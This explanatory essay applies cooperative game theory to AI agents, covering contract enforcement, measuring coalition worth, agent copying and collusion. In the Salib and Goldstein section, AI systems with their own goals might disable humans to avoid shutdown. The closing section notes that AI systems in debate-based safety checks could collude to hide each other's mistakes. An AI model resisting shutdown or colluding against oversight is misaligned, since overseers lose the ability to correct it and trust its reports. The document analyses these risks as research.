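A platform that knows who its customers are can impose a larger penalty than an escrow contract can. Both can hold A's 40 until A accepts the data, but the platform can also close B's account. Suppose B earns 15 a month there and has a monthly discount factor of 0.9. The account's future profits are worth 0.9 × 15 / (1 − 0.9) = 135, while careless work gains B an extra 20 once. If the platform expels every cheat it catches, it needs to catch only about 15% of them to deter B, even if B keeps the fee, whereas the escrow contract had to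 catch half.

Expulsion works only if B can't return under another name. A platform can require a bank account and proof of the principal's identity, which an open registry doesn't require. The platform can also examine messages and delivery records and correct its own mistakes.

This power makes the platform a player with its own interests. It may favour the client that brings in more business, or its own agents. It also decides which groups can make agreements. If it refused to handle contracts between C and just one other agent, C's Shapley value would fall from 40 to 20, as in the earlier example, even though C's abilities hadn't changed.

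A platform's decision may also be unlawful. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a currency exchange in Singapore, cut off its normal price data. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to use a price of about 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market price, if it had too little market data. Quoine's software automatically bought ether from B2C2 at this price for other customers, and Quoine cancelled the trades the next day.

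In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the trading platform Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing B2C2's trades, because the platform's terms made completed orders irreversible. A court can therefore overrule a platform that reverses a transaction, as well as one that refuses to.

### When do courts enforce agents' agreements?

AI agents are generally not parties to the contracts they make. The law treats them as tools, so a contract between two agents binds their principals. In the United States, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

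The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, is a text that countries can adopt for such cases. Under the model law, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. A contract is not invalid merely because no human took part in forming it.

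An agent whose actions are attributed to its principal may make a deal the principal never wanted. Suppose A offers 4,000 credits for the dataset instead of 40, and B accepts. An optional article of the model law would prevent B's principal from relying on the offer if A's principal could not reasonably have expected it and B's principal knew or should have known that.

In *Quoine v B2C2*, Quoine argued that the trades were void because the other customers had bought at an absurd price by mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the software, and found that he had not been trying to exploit such a mistake. Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who saw the trades would have known at once that something had gone wrong.

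The majority's approach suits software that always responds to the same input in the same way, as B2C2's did. It's harder to apply to a language model that negotiates its own terms, since the developer may know nothing about the deal. The model law's test seems more useful there, because it depends on what the principals could have expected.

In the dispute over careless data, A's principal could ask for damages of 40, the difference between the 55 due under the contract and the 15 that A received. A judge could consider evidence about quality and decide what the contract implied where its wording was incomplete. If B's principal lost, the court could order payment from assets that no one had deposited in advance. However, A's principal would have to identify B's principal, prove the breach and perhaps get the judgment enforced in another country, which would not be worth doing for 40 credits.

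Bushansky (2026), in *Smart Contracts*, argues that code can avoid the need for courts by making both sides perform at the same time, as in barter. Neither side can then take what it wants and refuse to perform. The argument is convincing when both sides exchange digital assets that the contract controls. But Bushansky also mentions buyers' fear of receiving defective goods, which simultaneous exchange doesn't remove. A could receive the file at the moment B receives the money and still find that the records are wrong.

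Code and courts can also enforce different agreements. A court may order B's principal to return money that a smart contract paid out as programmed. Courts will normally refuse to enforce a price-fixing agreement between competitors, such as the cartel described earlier, but a smart contract could still hold the members' deposits and pay out penalties. An analyst who assumes that every coalition can make binding agreements would need to check which agreements the law forbids.

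### Should AI systems have contract rights of their own?

Legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing the rule that only principals are bound. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider future AI systems that are highly capable and have different goals from ours. If such systems have no legal rights, people can switch them off or change their goals at will. Salib and Goldstein model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side does best by trying to disable the other, although both would be better off at peace.

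They argue that promising not to harm AI systems would not be enough, because the systems would have little reason to believe it. Instead, they would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AI systems could then profit from many small exchanges, and either side would lose all future trade by attacking the other. Cooperation is possible in the repeated data exchange for the same reason.

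The argument is weaker if the AI system gains little from trade. A system that can do everything more cheaply than people may have less to lose from conflict, and property rights would let it accumulate resources to use in a conflict. Repeated interaction also sustains cooperation only if neither side can win everything with a single attack.

Courts would face practical problems too. If B can copy itself, move its money to the copy and shut down, it's unclear whom A should sue. A company could also give its agent a small budget and let the agent take responsibility for bad work. If B owned only 10 credits, A could recover only 10 of the 40 it was owed, while a claim against B's principal might have recovered all 40. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is meant for systems that pursue their own goals. For an agent that sells datasets on a company's behalf, replacing the company's liability with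 the agent's would make the agent's promises less binding.

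## What could AI agents pay each other in, and can their joint worth be measured?

Even if a court or an escrow contract guarantees every agreement, writing v(AB) = 60 still assumes that A and B can transfer the 60 between them in some currency, and that 60 is the right figure. Researchers can check the figure more directly for AI agents than for people, because they can run the same agents again.

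### Whose money is it?

Most agents that trade today spend a principal's money. If the stakes are small compared with what each principal owns, a credit is worth about the same to both principals, and utility is close to transferable. But the agents do the bargaining, and an agent's instructions may weight money differently than its principal does. Suppose A's principal tells it to buy a dataset from B for no more than 50 credits and doesn't mention saving. A then has no reason to prefer a price of 30 to a price of 50, so B can charge the extra 20 credits without resistance. The analyst's figures would describe the principals' payoffs correctly but predict the division of the gains badly. Telling A to maximize the value of the data minus the price would fix this.

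Designers who train agents on a reward can make utility transferable by moving reward from one agent to another, as Christoffersen and colleagues did with their contracts. In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) let language-model agents negotiate such transfers themselves. In their Escape Room game, one agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever, which lets the other earn 10 by walking through a door. If the agent that escapes hands over 5.5, each ends up with 4.5. This works because the experimenters set both agents to pursue the same kind of points. Once training is over, an extra point doesn't affect what an agent does unless the agent has learned to respond to offers of payment.

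Money and points are not the only candidates.

| Currency | When a unit is worth the same to both agents | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Both principals are rich compared with the stakes | Spending caps and fees |
| Computing time | Both agents have equally valuable work waiting for it | Unused time expires, and the operator may forbid resale |
| Access to data or tools | Rarely | The giver often loses nothing, and access is hard to divide |
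| Task credit, such as points or reward | The designer has set both agents to maximize it | It buys nothing outside the designer's system |

Computing time and access work better as goods to trade than as currencies. If A has ten hours of computing time that expire tonight, they may be worth nothing to A and 20 credits to B. If A shares its access to a database, B may gain 30 while A loses nothing. The joint worth of A and B should include these gains, but A can't use either asset to compensate B credit for credit, because B's gain doesn't equal A's loss. If the agents also have money, they can set a price for both assets.

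When agents pay each other in money, the practical limit on payments will often be a spending cap, like those in AP2's mandates. In the earlier game with fixed shares, A has to pay B and C at least 10 of its 70 to stop them from leaving as a pair. If A's principal has capped such payments at 5, B and C leave and A earns nothing, although it could have kept 60.

### Do language models have stable trade-offs?

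If an agent has aims of its own, the analyst needs to know whether there is something it would accept as payment at a steady rate. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for stable preferences in 23 language models. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, $500,000 or 10 terabytes of cloud storage, and made each model choose between two at a time. They asked each question in both orders, so a model that always picked option A would count as indifferent.

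They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average and a variance to allow for inconsistent answers. For example, if two outcomes' averages differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the one with the higher average 84% of the time.

The largest models were fairly consistent. Fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. GPT-4o's rankings changed little when the researchers translated the questions into other languages or placed them after long extracts of code.

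Consistent preferences are not enough for transferable utility, however. To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to a model's utility for N units of a good. An agent that valued money this way would be risk-averse. It would value an even chance of 10 or 1,000 credits at only 100, although the average payout is 505.

Exchange rates would also depend on the quantity whenever a differs between goods. Suppose an agent's utility is ln N for N credits and 2 ln M + ln 100 for M terabytes of storage. One terabyte is then as good to the agent as 100 credits, but ten terabytes are as good as 10,000, so no single price per terabyte applies to every quantity.

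Mazeika and colleagues used these curves mainly to compare lives and wellbeing. They left out anything the curve fitted badly, so the close fit of the remaining cases is weak evidence about goods in general. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but note that the model may deny this preference if asked outright. A model can therefore answer one kind of question consistently and contradict those answers when asked in another way.

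GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later also fit the theory poorly, because they followed a hyperbolic discount curve, which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose an agent values a payment n months away at its amount divided by 1 + 0.1n. It would rather have 108 credits in thirteen months than 100 in twelve. A year later, it would rather have the 100 immediately than wait another month for the 108, so it would want to change the deal. The constant discount factor in the repeated data exchange rules out such reversals.

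All these answers are stated preferences, because the model received neither the kayak nor the $500,000. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time. Carrying out the model's choice, for instance by making a real donation, would provide better evidence, especially if the model had to give up something else to get it. Even then, an agent that buys data for a principal may follow the principal's instructions regardless of its own preferences.

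### Rerunning a team without some of its members

A manager who wants to know what an employee contributes can't have the others repeat the same project without that person and with no memory of the first attempt. With programs, this is possible:

1. Choose a set of tasks and decide what each success is worth.
2. For every possible group of agents, start fresh copies and let them organize the work as well as they can.
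3. Run each group on every task, subtract the cost of computing and take the average.

With n agents there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups to test. With ten agents, testing every group once on each of 100 tasks would take 102,300 runs. With twenty agents, there are more than a million groups.

When an analyst removes an agent, the remaining agents need to be able to reorganize, because the characteristic function is supposed to give the best that a group can do. If A normally assigns the work and the analyst removes A without letting B or C take over, B and C may look worthless as a pair. Even when agents can reorganize, a test covers only the arrangements that someone tried, so it tends to underestimate a group's worth.

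The results are also noisy. If a group succeeds half the time, a test with 20 tasks has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and reducing that to 2 points requires about 2,400 tasks.

Such errors can change the predicted outcome. Suppose a client pays 120 for each success. All three agents together always succeed, each pair succeeds 62.5% of the time, and a lone agent never does. Each pair is worth 75, so the core is not empty; it would be if each pair were worth more than 80. An analyst who tests each pair on 20 tasks will wrongly conclude that the core is empty about one time in five. With 500 tasks per pair, this happens less than one time in a thousand.

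An analyst who wants only the Shapley value can save work by estimating it from a random sample of the orders in which agents might join. For twenty agents, 200 random orders require measuring the worth of at most 4,000 groups. The core is harder to check this way, because the sample may miss the only group that would reject a division.

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) notes that comparing two designs that differ by one agent may be enough to decide whether to add that agent. But the difference an agent makes to the total is a poor basis for dividing money. In the original three-agent game, removing any one agent lowers the total by 60, so paying each agent that amount would cost 180, and only 120 is available.

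Hua and colleagues run into this problem when they adapt the Shapley value for use after a task. Their formula, as written, uses an agent's contribution to the full group in place of its contribution to each smaller one. In Escape Room, it would credit each agent with 9, although together they earn only 9.

The agents also estimate contributions by reasoning about what happened, without rerunning the task. In a simulated software company that built a body-mass calculator, the agent acting as chief technology officer received 25% of the credit. A weighted count of the code, decisions, documents and fixes gave it 5% to 12%.

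### Calculating worth from test scores

Testing each agent separately is much cheaper than testing every group. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, did this with six agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. They scored each agent from 0 to 1 on mathematics, facts and logic, and defined the worth of a group as

v(S) = (average over the three skills of the best member's score) − 0.15 × |S|^1.3.

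The subtracted amount represents coordination overhead. For example, one GPT-4 agent scored 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76, and one Claude agent scored 0.59, 0.81 and 0.71. The higher score in each position gives an average of 0.75. Subtracting the overhead of 0.37 for two agents leaves 0.38 for the pair, or 0.19 each, compared with 0.57 and 0.55 when they work alone.

With these scores, every group of two or more is worth less than 0.2 per member, while every agent is worth more than 0.5 alone, so all six should work alone. Yet Guo and colleagues report an average coalition size of 2.1. They also report that 73% of episodes ended in a stable grouping when they prompted the agents to compare skills, likely results and coordination costs.

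This is probably because the researchers tested stability by asking the models whether they wanted to move, rather than by comparing the calculated payoffs. The 73% is therefore how often the models said they were content to stay.

The formula also assumes that a group always benefits fully from its best member. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote. One is always right, and the other two are each right half the time, independently of each other. The group is then right only 75% of the time, which a formula based on test scores can't reflect. It also can't reflect that two particular agents work unusually well together, because the cost depends only on the size of the group.

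Guo and colleagues also divide each group's worth equally and allow no side payments. In one of their examples, a strong agent is worth 0.85 alone, a weak one 0.25, and the two together 0.63. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, since half of 0.63 is more than 0.25, and the strong agent then gains by leaving, so no grouping is stable. If the weak agent needed the strong one's consent, the two would stay apart, because even the whole 0.63 is less than the 0.85 the strong agent gets alone.

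### Does adding agents raise output?

In that example, the two agents are worth 1.10 apart and only 0.63 together. Cooperative theorists usually assume the opposite, a property called superadditivity. It means that for any two coalitions S and T with no members in common,

v(S and T together) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

Superadditivity is usually justified on the grounds that a merged coalition can let everyone carry on as before. If A and B gain nothing by working together, they can work separately and add up their earnings. Superadditivity therefore fails only if merging forces the agents to coordinate, or if outsiders or regulators respond to the merger. When it holds, having everyone in one coalition is efficient but not necessarily stable. For example, the three-agent game is superadditive when pairs earn 90, but its core is empty.

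In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team design, all with the same limit on total computing. In the simplest team design, agents worked separately and a final step combined their answers. The other designs used an orchestrator to direct the work, debate among equal agents, or both. The table shows the average success rate of single agents and of the best team design for each set of tasks.

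| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study news about regulation, another could study company filings and a third could study the effects on operations. An orchestrator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did necessary work. The worst design in Minecraft lowered the success rate to 17%.

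Across all tasks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%. This is a reason not to add agents by default, but it doesn't estimate v(S), because a coalition can choose how to organize itself. If the agents used the best option for each set of tasks, including working alone, the average change would be about +16%. That figure is somewhat too high because the best options were chosen after the results were known.

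Suppose three agents each have enough computing for one of the experiment's financial analyses, there are plenty of analyses to do, and a client pays 100 for each success. Working separately, the agents expect to earn 3 × 34.9 = 104.7 in total. If they pool their computing and work on three analyses as a team, they expect 3 × 63.1 = 189.3, so the coalition is worth more than its members are separately. In Minecraft, the same calculation gives 170.4 separately and 103.8 as a team. But a coalition's members can choose to work separately, so the coalition is worth 170.4 and superadditivity holds with equality.

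Computing costs could outweigh some of the smaller gains. Teams with an orchestrator succeeded about as often as single agents across all tasks, but had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. For office work, the best team's advantage is worth 3.5 credits per task if a success pays 100. If a single agent's attempt costs 2 credits and the team uses three times as much computing, the team costs 4 credits more, which exceeds its advantage.

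Kim and colleagues found that using a team rarely improved results when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, although office work was an exception. The smallest differences in the table may be noise, because the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks, which left a margin of error of roughly 20 points for each combination of model and design. Anthropic had also withdrawn one of the nine models before those two tests, so researchers can't always rerun an agent, even though it is a program.

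Adding agents eventually stopped improving performance. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents, and with one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members. Token use doesn't measure a team's worth, but this result also suggests that a grand coalition of hundreds of agents would do better to divide into smaller teams.

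### When the test leaves out other agents

A group may perform differently when other agents are working at the same time. Suppose a client pays A and B 60 if they finish within an hour, which they always do on an empty test server. If C's job runs on the same server, they meet the deadline only 70% of the time and earn an average of 42. In the original three-agent game, a worth of 42 for A and B would raise C's highest possible payoff in the core from 60 to 78. Teams may cause more of this congestion than single agents, since Kim and colleagues' orchestrated teams took nearly four times as many turns to complete a task.

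When agents use the same data, what some of them do with it can harm or help the others. C loses if A and B buy exclusive rights to a source it needs, and gains if they publish a corrected version. A test that gives every group its own copy of the data would miss both effects.

Tests with fixed prices don't measure the effects of competition. If A leaves the three-agent cartel described earlier, a test that holds the price at the cartel's 18 would put A's profit at 96. In the market, competition would lower the price to 14, and A would earn 64.

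To measure such effects, an analyst has to run each coalition while the outsiders are working too, and repeat this for each way the outsiders might group themselves. The number of cases grows even faster than the number of coalitions, so with more than a few agents the analyst can test only the groupings that seem likely.

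## Will societies of AI agents fit the theory better than human societies?

Such measurements describe one team of agents at one time. Some researchers predict more generally that AI agents will find it easier than people do to make and keep agreements. If they are right, cooperative game theory could come to describe AI agents better than the people and firms it was meant for. The researchers rarely draw that conclusion. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, write in a footnote that the theory "may yet play a role" in their field, but they work mainly with non-cooperative games. The researchers' arguments still bear on the theory's assumptions, especially the assumption that any group can make a binding agreement.

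### New ways to commit

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, and Conitzer and Oesterheld together support the following argument:

1. When rational parties fail to cooperate, they either lack information or cannot make credible promises.
2. Software can make promises credible in ways that people can't, for example by letting others read its code.
3. AI agents will therefore reach some agreements that people in the same position would miss.

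Dafoe and colleagues consider conditional commitments the most important kind. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, one player can secure mutual cooperation by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does. People find such commitments hard to make alone because they must bind themselves to a whole pattern of behaviour. A rare example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which US states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national vote once enough other states have made the same promise.

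Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe gradual disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options and check each other's progress. Each player gives up options because doing so leads the other to continue. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that this always makes cooperation possible if players can also give up particular ways of choosing at random, which a programmer could do by adding a few lines of code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that an AI agent could itself serve as a commitment device. It could apply a promise to complicated circumstances, which would help with incomplete contracts.

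The second premise is about what software could do. The conclusion also requires owners to want their agents to be readable to other parties and bound by agreements, and companies that keep their models secret give up much of the advantage.

### Cheap bargaining

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, start from the premise that the costs of using markets explain much of how people organize firms and markets. These are the costs of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side has complied. The paper's second premise is that AI agents can do this work very cheaply. It concludes that agents will make deals that were not worth making before, and that the boundaries between firms and markets will shift.

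*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) extends the argument to public disputes. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, a delivery truck's agent pays residents for the right to bring diesel fumes into their street, or takes another route if that is cheaper. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a single price for accepting a factory's pollution.

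A characteristic function gives a worth to every possible coalition, including thousands of strangers who could never have organized themselves. Easier bargaining makes the worths of such coalitions more realistic. AI agents may also make some solutions easier to use. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962 for matching, say, workers with employers. It produces a stable matching, in which no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. But it needs everyone's full ranking of the options, which people find tedious to produce. An AI agent could work out a ranking from a written description of what its principal wants.

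However, easier bargaining doesn't make the resulting deals binding. Krier accepts this, noting that the residents need a court if the trucking company refuses to pay them. He also discusses the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that nobody outside a government can enforce its promises. Krier replies that public records and automated audits would increase the penalty for breaking such promises, but that penalty may be too small to make a government keep them.

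Private information also remains a problem. Suppose a developer needs the consent of three homeowners, who would accept 40, 60 and 80. Krier proposes that each homeowner privately enters a minimum, and that software combines the figures into one offer with the same payment for everyone. He argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because it can only make the deal fail, but the third homeowner can gain. All three will agree only if the payment is at least 80, so the third homeowner's figure sets the price. Reporting 80 honestly brings that homeowner no gain, so claiming 100 loses nothing if the deal fails and gains 20 if the developer will pay 300 in total. Krier also suggests charging people a percentage of the price they claim, which would discourage exaggeration but would also penalize people who really value their homes highly.

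Krier grants that wealth also affects the result. A poor farmer may sell the right to pollute cheaply because he needs cash, so a credit is not worth the same to both sides and utility isn't transferable. When bargaining takes almost no effort, people may also do too much of it. Shahidi and colleagues point to employers who receive so many AI-written applications that they struggle to find the right candidate.

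### What agents still lack

Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that markets depend on legal rules for identifying their participants. Without registered identities, nobody could sue a debtor or keep a credit record. AI agents have no comparable system, so Hadfield and Koh conclude that someone must build institutions for them. One option they discuss is legal personhood, which would let an agent sue and be sued in its own name.

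*Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild's comment on Shahidi and colleagues' chapter, describes another obstacle. Large platforms profit from keeping customers inside their own systems, so they may stop agents from communicating with agents elsewhere. If A and B are on different platforms, v(AB) may be zero however well they could work together.

The optimists share many of these concerns. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether the overall effect on welfare will be good. Krier, Nenad Tomašev and others argue that general capability may first appear in groups of agents with complementary skills, and that safety researchers have paid too little attention to this possibility. The abstract of their paper appears in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* (2025).

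### Is the set of players fixed?

A cooperative game starts with a list of players. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention and defines a game by a finite set of players. That works for an experiment with six models, but outside the laboratory an operator can copy an agent, merge it with another, update it, shut it down or run it under several names.

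Suppose A pays B 40 for a dataset, and B promises not to sell the same data to C, who would pay 30 for it. B puts down a deposit of 60, which it loses if the enforcer catches a breach. The enforcer catches 80% of sales that B makes itself, so selling to C would cost B 48 on average. That is more than C would pay, so B keeps its promise. Then B's operator copies B, along with the data, and the copy sells to C under another name. Whether that sale is a breach depends on whom the contract binds.

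| The contract binds | Chance that the enforcer can prove a breach | Average penalty | Net gain from the copy's sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the program named B | 0%, because the copy promised nothing | 0 | 30 |
| B and all its copies | 30%, because the copy is hard to trace | 18 | 12 |
| B's principal, who must register every agent | 80% | 48 | −18 |

In the second case, the deposit would have to be at least 100 to prevent the sale. Shutting down the copy would achieve little, because the operator still has B and can make another copy. Shahidi and colleagues describe the same weakness on platforms, where a person with a banned account can open more accounts. But punishing every copy can be unfair. If ten unrelated principals run the same agent and one of them cheats, expelling all ten copies punishes nine principals who did nothing wrong.

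Copies also change how the players divide their gains. Suppose A and B can earn 60 together and nothing apart, so the Shapley value gives each 30. If B's owner adds a copy that can do the same work, and the two copies bargain separately, the Shapley value gives A 40 and each copy 10, so the owner receives 20. The core gives A all 60, because A can always turn to the other copy. If the owner instead divides B's data between two agents and the job needs both, the Shapley value gives each of the three agents 20, so the owner receives 40. An analyst who counts each program as a player therefore lets the owner choose a Shapley value of 20, 30 or 40 for the same data and work.

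Replacing an agent can undermine a self-enforcing agreement. In the monthly exchange of datasets, B keeps its word if its discount factor is at least 0.45. Suppose the factor is 0.9, but each month there is a 60% chance that B's operator replaces B with a new agent, which A treats as a stranger. A punishment then lasts only until the replacement, so the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is below 0.45, and B does better by cheating. If the new agent inherits B's record, the factor remains 0.9 and the agreement holds.

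Uncertainty about identity sometimes helps agents cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a game in which player 1 can give player 2 $10, which is tripled to $30, and player 2 can then return some of it. Suppose player 1 first simulates player 2 and makes the real payment only if the simulated player 2 returns $15. Player 2 can't tell whether it is in the simulation, and it cares only about real money. Returning $15 earns it $15 in either case, provided its other run does the same. Keeping everything earns it $30 if the situation is real and nothing if it is a simulation. So if player 2 thinks the chance of being in a simulation is at least one half, it does at least as well by returning $15. But Conitzer and Oesterheld note that philosophers disagree about how an agent should calculate that chance.

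Researchers have started to study these problems. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on economic institutions for artificial agents, cites work by Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein on how to count AI systems when assigning liability. It also cites a study of how authority should carry over when someone replaces an agent, copies it or restores an earlier version.

Firms raise similar difficulties, since they merge, split and set up subsidiaries. Hadfield and Koh point out that a firm is a fiction created by corporate law. Legal systems keep track of firms through registration and rules that determine who inherits their debts. A similar register for AI agents could list each principal as one player, however many programs it runs. The premise of a fixed set of players would then be about as accurate for AI agents as it is for firms.

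### The human baseline

Rothschild complains that people often compare AI agents with an ideal decision maker instead of the humans they would replace. The opposite mistake is to assume that agents have perfect contracts and humans have none. Dafoe and colleagues list ways that societies already make promises credible, including credit cards, consumer protection laws and constitutions. Firms can outlive their staff, which gives them a reputation to protect. AI agents would therefore help most where courts are too slow or expensive to enforce agreements.

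Reputation can also fail to sustain cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of cheating spreads through a social network. As conditions gradually worsen, the network can switch suddenly from everyone cooperating to nobody cooperating. The model applies to any players who rely on news from others, so cooperation among AI agents could collapse in the same way.

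Much human cooperation, however, depends on norms. Social sanctions enforce some of these norms, but people also keep promises when they expect no punishment. In experiments with the game in which player 1's $10 triples, human players generally give money in both roles. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that the players may worry about their reputation or feel that keeping everything is wrong. Dafoe and colleagues cite evidence that people may contribute more to a shared fund when they have to decide quickly, which suggests that many people cooperate out of habit rather than calculation.

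An analyst who counts only enforceable deals will therefore underestimate what some human groups can achieve. The same method would be more accurate for agents that care only about their own payoffs, because they would achieve less without enforcement. A society of such agents could fit the theory better than a human society while cooperating less. Language models fall in between, since some kept nearly all their unenforced promises in the contract experiments and others broke most of them. Training can also move an agent away from human habits. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper, cites an experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach agreement with people more often than one trained to imitate humans.

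A fair test would have people and AI agents play the same coalition game with the same enforcer, and compare both groups' behaviour with the core.

### Would a better fit be good?

Anything that helps agents keep promises also helps them keep promises to harm others. In the cartel described earlier, the three sellers earn a total of 144 if they restrict output and 108 if they compete. Customers get a benefit of 162 beyond what they pay under competition, but only 72 under the cartel. The cartel therefore earns the sellers an extra 36 while reducing the customers' benefit by 90.

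The sellers' inability to trust one another protects the customers. Each member of the cartel is supposed to sell 4 units and earn 48. If the other two keep to that, the third can sell 8 units and earn 64. The cartel may therefore collapse unless a smart contract enforces the agreement, which courts won't do. A deposit of 20 from each seller would be enough to make cheating unprofitable. The sellers would then better fit the theory's first assumption, that agreements are binding, but the customers would be worse off.

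Collusion could also weaken safety measures. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that some proposals for making AI safe depend on competition between AI systems, for example when two systems debate each other's claims. If those systems could make binding deals, they might agree not to point out each other's mistakes.

Commitment also helps agents make threats, which is why Hammond and colleagues call it "dual-use". A deposit can make extortion credible, as it did for the threat to flood a marketplace. Suppose C can overload B's server, which would cost B 50 and C 10. C has put down a deposit of 20, which it loses if B refuses to pay and C doesn't attack. B would then do better to pay anything up to 50, although C has produced nothing.

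Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge such harms but argue that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate are good on balance. They give three reasons. Cooperation benefits the parties directly, while harm to outsiders is a side effect and will often be smaller than the benefit. Improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train and end up evenly matched. And in both evolution and history, large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small groups that live at others' expense.

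The cartel is a counterexample to the first reason, since the side effect is two and a half times as large as the direct gain. Krier's answer would be to let the customers organize too. They could pay the sellers 60 to compete, which would leave both sides better off than under the cartel, the customers by 30 and the sellers by 24. But each customer gets the lower price whether or not it contributes, so many would leave the payment to others. The payment would also reward sellers for threatening to form a cartel. A law against cartels avoids both problems, and Krier wants the law to set the outer limits on what agents may do.

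The second reason holds if each side sees the other's commitments in time. If B commits never to pay and C, who hasn't seen this, commits to attack, both lose.

Dafoe and colleagues also ask whether commitments that need every party's consent, such as contracts, might favour cooperation over coercion. Requiring consent would stop C's threat, because B would never agree to it, but it wouldn't stop the cartel, because all three sellers consent and the customers have no say. To prevent a cartel, someone has to detect the agreement and forbid it. *Colosseum* (2026) proposes a way to audit groups of cooperating agents for collusion, and cites work by Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) on adapting methods used against human collusion to AI agents.
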